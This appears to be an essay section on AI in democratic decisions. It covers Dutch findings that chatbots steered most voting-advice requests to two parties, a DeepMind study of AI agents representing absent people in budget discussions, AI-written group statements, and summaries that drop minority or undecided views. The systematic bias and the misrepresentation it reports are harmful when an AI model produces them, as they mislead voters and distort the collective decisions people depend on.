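Chatbots that recommend a party also have to infer a vote from a few stated opinions. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its press release *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%.

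Chatbots recommended the far-right PVV in about 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25% (Dutch News, *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). Several other parties hardly ever came first, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, *Don't ask AI for election advice*, 2025). A centrist could therefore have described her views accurately and received a recommendation for a party at one end of the spectrum.

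Mistakes like these don't cancel out when many people ask, because they favour the same parties each time. A lifelong Christian Democrat would probably notice if the chatbot recommended the wrong party, but an undecided voter would have little to check the answer against.

Better instructions may not be enough to make AI voting advice reliable. In an answer to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, a minister said that AI voting aids for the 2026 municipal elections remained unreliable even under very strict instructions. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones in those elections. The models probably had less information about local parties.

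Some people want chatbots to stop giving voting advice. Euronews (2025) reports a proposal that chatbots refuse these requests as they refuse questions about improvised weapons, and Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks a ban goes too far. Ordinary voting tools mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, whereas a chatbot can start from whatever a person knows and answer her questions at any hour. Erikson would keep the advice and have independent auditors check it.

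Audits would catch a chatbot that sent everyone to the same two parties. They would be less helpful when a voter's opinions aren't settled, because an auditor needs a correct answer to compare the advice with. The voting advice tools Kieskompas and StemWijzer supply that answer for a person with fixed opinions, but if a person would answer their questions differently next week, the party they recommend might change too.

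### Arguing for someone

An agent that represents someone at a meeting has to give reasons, answer objections and decide what to concede, as well as predict a vote. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested such agents at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each of 746 Americans helped to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. When the topic was privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

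Every participant went through three processes, in random order and on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion themselves, with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In both of these, a separate AI wrote and revised the budget. In the remaining process, there was no discussion, and a single AI interviewed the participant and set the budget based on that interview and four simulated ones.

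| Process | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) | Average change in the participant's own budget |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 | 15.4 points |
| Being represented by an agent | 6.9 | 13.9 points |
| Giving input to a single AI | 6.1 | Not given |

Participants preferred taking part most, being represented second, and giving input to a single AI least. Anthis and colleagues report that, on a questionnaire about each process, representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part. On the ratings in the table, where participants compared the processes directly, it closed only a little over half of the gap. It did better on fairness, where it came close to taking part.

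When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare being represented by an AI with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split. Participants had just tried being represented, but no one in the study had discussed the budget with other people, so they had to imagine that discussion.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't say. This is good evidence that the agents kept to what people had told them, but not that people had thought carefully about what they said. If the resident says in a five-minute interview that she supports groundwater sales, and her agent repeats this, she can truthfully rate it as accurate even though she has never thought about wells. Some people might also approve of an agent that misrepresented them, since many participants in the choice blindness experiments accepted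 answers they had never given.

Satisfaction is even less relevant, because it depends on whether the process was pleasant and easy and how hard the agent pushed. Participants whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder, were keener on being represented. People with more positive attitudes to AI were more satisfied with every process. Judgments of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between taking part and being represented, so something else about taking part must have mattered to people.

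### Why an absent person can't reconsider

An agent can miss changes in the budget its person wants. A change of 14 points is roughly equivalent to moving 14% of the money from one priority to another. People who had an agent changed their budgets almost as much as people who took part, but the agent had to work from the interview. By the end, it had often argued for a budget its person no longer quite wanted.

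Some people may have changed their budgets without reconsidering them. No group simply gave its budget twice, so the study's results can't be used to distinguish people who were persuaded by a good argument from people whose answers would have changed anyway. The agent was defending an outdated view if people changed their minds for good reasons, and an unsettled one if their answers would have changed regardless.

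Suppose an orchard owner at the county's meeting offers to pay into a fund that would deepen any shallow well his pumping affects. The resident had told her agent that she opposed sales because of her aunt's well. Had she been there, she might have accepted the offer, asked who would control the fund, or realised that she cared more about her aunt being consulted than about the money. Her agent can guess which she would have done, but it can't find out by thinking harder, because she might not have known herself until she heard the offer. Anthis and colleagues list the person's absence at such moments among the risks of their method.

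An agent's influence may also depend on things unrelated to the strength of its person's case. In 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, agents had more influence over the final budget when they were instructed to write at length, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. A resident who knew this could instruct her agent to write at length and cooperate less. Someone with an unformed view is unlikely to give detailed instructions, so on a busy panel her agent may concede the most.

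### Condensing many views into one text

The best-known AI system for turning a group's opinions into a shared statement is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that collective decisions should rest on an exchange of reasons. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the leading draft. Members criticise it, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

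Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards. Prediction has a limited role because it only helps to choose drafts, and members can object to the result. Someone who reads a draft and realises that she disagrees with her own first answer can say so in her criticism.

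Generative social choice, first described in 2023, produces a set of statements for different parts of a group instead of one for everybody. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) cites its finding that 84% of participants thought their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. But many people have firm views on abortion, and they might be better able to judge a statement about it than one about groundwater. More recently, Gudiño-Rosero built agents from the records of Swiss members of parliament and had the agents within each party deliberate. Their joint statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, mostly for left-wing and centrist parties.

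Agreement on a text can also be too easy. When Anthis and colleagues had their agents write open-ended policies, the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment in 1,000 discussions, and the simulated people they represented were readily satisfied too. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. Lazar and Manuali suspect that AI-written statements sometimes win support by being vague enough to hide a disagreement. Nearly every resident could endorse "groundwater sales should be fair to owners and neighbours", including those who would vote in opposite ways.

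### Whose opinions drop out

A county might receive thousands of written opinions, and not everyone would read the summary closely enough to object. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and tested 18 language models on summarising them. They also had 4,500 other people rate some of the summaries, and used the ratings to train software that scored, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion.

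To study minority views, the researchers asked a further 1,000 people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. People who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' got lower scores than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. They also used software to pick out unusual opinions, such as the view that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. These opinions scored about 0.03 to 0.04 lower than others, whereas randomly chosen groups differed by 0.001 or 0.002.

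The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Many people who felt they were in a minority had said ordinary things, often hesitantly. One wrote that they weren't sure whether tariffs would help or harm and that more data was needed. Someone who hasn't formed a preference might honestly answer this way, so a summary may leave out the people who say they haven't decided.

The gaps are small, and the software's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). The software might itself give low scores to hesitant or unusual writing. But the pattern appeared in every model and on all ten questions. The order in which the models received the opinions made no meaningful difference.

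Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, suggest calculating the overall verdict before any model writes prose. They tried this on film reviews. Software recorded what each critic thought of the plot, the script and so on, then calculated the combined verdict that disagreed least with the critics as a whole. They used a language model only to put this verdict into words. Some strong models did well without the extra step, but it let weaker models do well too.

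For the groundwater measure, the county would still need to publish how many residents are on each side. If 70 residents favour sales and 30 oppose them, a yes verdict disagrees with 30 people and a no verdict with 70, so the verdict with the least total disagreement is just the majority's answer. A summary should also report that 30 people objected, and why. It should count the undecided separately, since a model that has to describe each opinion as for or against will count them as one or the other.

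### Time, access and the case against

Lazar and Manuali oppose giving AI a formal role in political decisions, even if it becomes accurate. They object to AI representatives partly because these systems treat preferences as fixed. An AI that learns someone's views from a survey and then votes for her gives her no chance to update them. They accept that repeated consultation could solve this, but think a deeper problem would remain, because people also change their views by meeting those they disagree with and seeing the matter from the other side. If an AI only gives her a summary of an opponent's argument, she misses that meeting.

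They also value participation for its own sake, and say that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. One can read this as a worry about lost skills. Someone whose agent has handled every ballot for ten years may be worse at judging a measure than when she started, and so less able to notice when the agent misrepresents her views.

Their other main objection is that people on the losing side have less reason to accept a common position determined by a language model. After an ordinary vote, a resident who lost can see how everybody's choices produced the result, but she can't inspect or repeat the step in which a language model went against her.

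One argument for letting an agent represent a resident is that the resident may otherwise have no representation, while the people who do attend discussions may have more money, more free time or more at stake. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could take part in far more discussions than any person could, including technical discussions that would require training and those that rely on private information.

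The case for letting an AI agent speak for an absent person is strong when she has a view and lacks only the time to express it. An owner who has thought about her water right for years could brief an agent well. The case is much weaker for somebody who hasn't formed a view, because she also needs time to form one, and sending an agent in her place doesn't give her that time. The county could help her more with an evening meeting, a recording or a chatbot that explains the measure in her own language. Lazar and Manuali favour uses like the chatbot, in which AI helps citizens find and understand information.

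People also seem to distinguish between an AI that helps them decide and one that decides for them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in community decisions. When asked how they would most like such decisions handled, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so the reluctance to hand over decisions isn't limited to AI.

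Respondents' views on letting an AI argue for them were less clear-cut. In the survey, 26.6% would be comfortable with an AI representing their arguments, but only 9.5% would let one attend a meeting in their place. Anthis and colleagues' participants were much more favorable, perhaps because they had tried an agent on a budget that wouldn't affect them. The survey's respondents were mostly young, online and urban, so its percentages don't describe the world's population.

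It also found that lack of time isn't the only obstacle. Nearly half of respondents said one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. An agent that speaks for them in a meeting wouldn't help with that if decision-makers ignore the meeting.

### When delegation is defensible

A representative should be able to report that a person has no settled view, and the county should record this as an answer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 residents have settled views on the groundwater measure, with 120 for and 180 against. The other 700 haven't decided, but their agents vote anyway, and 65% of those agents vote yes because the models lean that way.

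| What the agents do | Yes | No | No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for everyone | 575 | 425 | 0 |
| Vote only for people with settled views | 120 | 180 | 700 |

In the first case, the county would announce a clear majority for sales, though most residents with a view oppose them. In the second, it would learn that it needs to explain the measure before asking again. An agent could look for unsettled views by rewording its questions, repeating them a week later and checking whether the person can give a reason, though it would make mistakes. Rewarding agents for winning arguments would discourage them from admitting doubt, so the designers shouldn't judge an agent by how much of the budget it wins.

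An agent should refer new trade-offs back to the person it represents. When the orchard owner offers his fund, the resident's agent could send her the offer and the main objection to it, and ask her to decide by the next evening. Until she replied, it could ask questions on her behalf but couldn't accept the offer. This would slow the meeting down, and an agent that consulted her about every detail would save her no time. It could instead settle matters that follow from what she has already decided, for example by insisting that the fund cover her aunt's well, and consult her when an offer sets two of her concerns against each other. If such conflicts keep arising, she probably needs to take part herself.

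The agent's authority should also be narrow and easy to withdraw. The resident could let it argue for well owners at one meeting but not vote. She could then read a record of what it said and correct it before the county decides. Everyone's agents should follow the same rules on length and speaking order, and preferably run on the same model, so that nobody gains from having a pushier one. Within these limits, an agent could be useful to her even before she has a view. Team Mirai's chatbot helped citizens turn complaints into specific proposals, and her agent could turn her worry about her aunt into a question for the orchard owner, then bring back his answer for her to think about.
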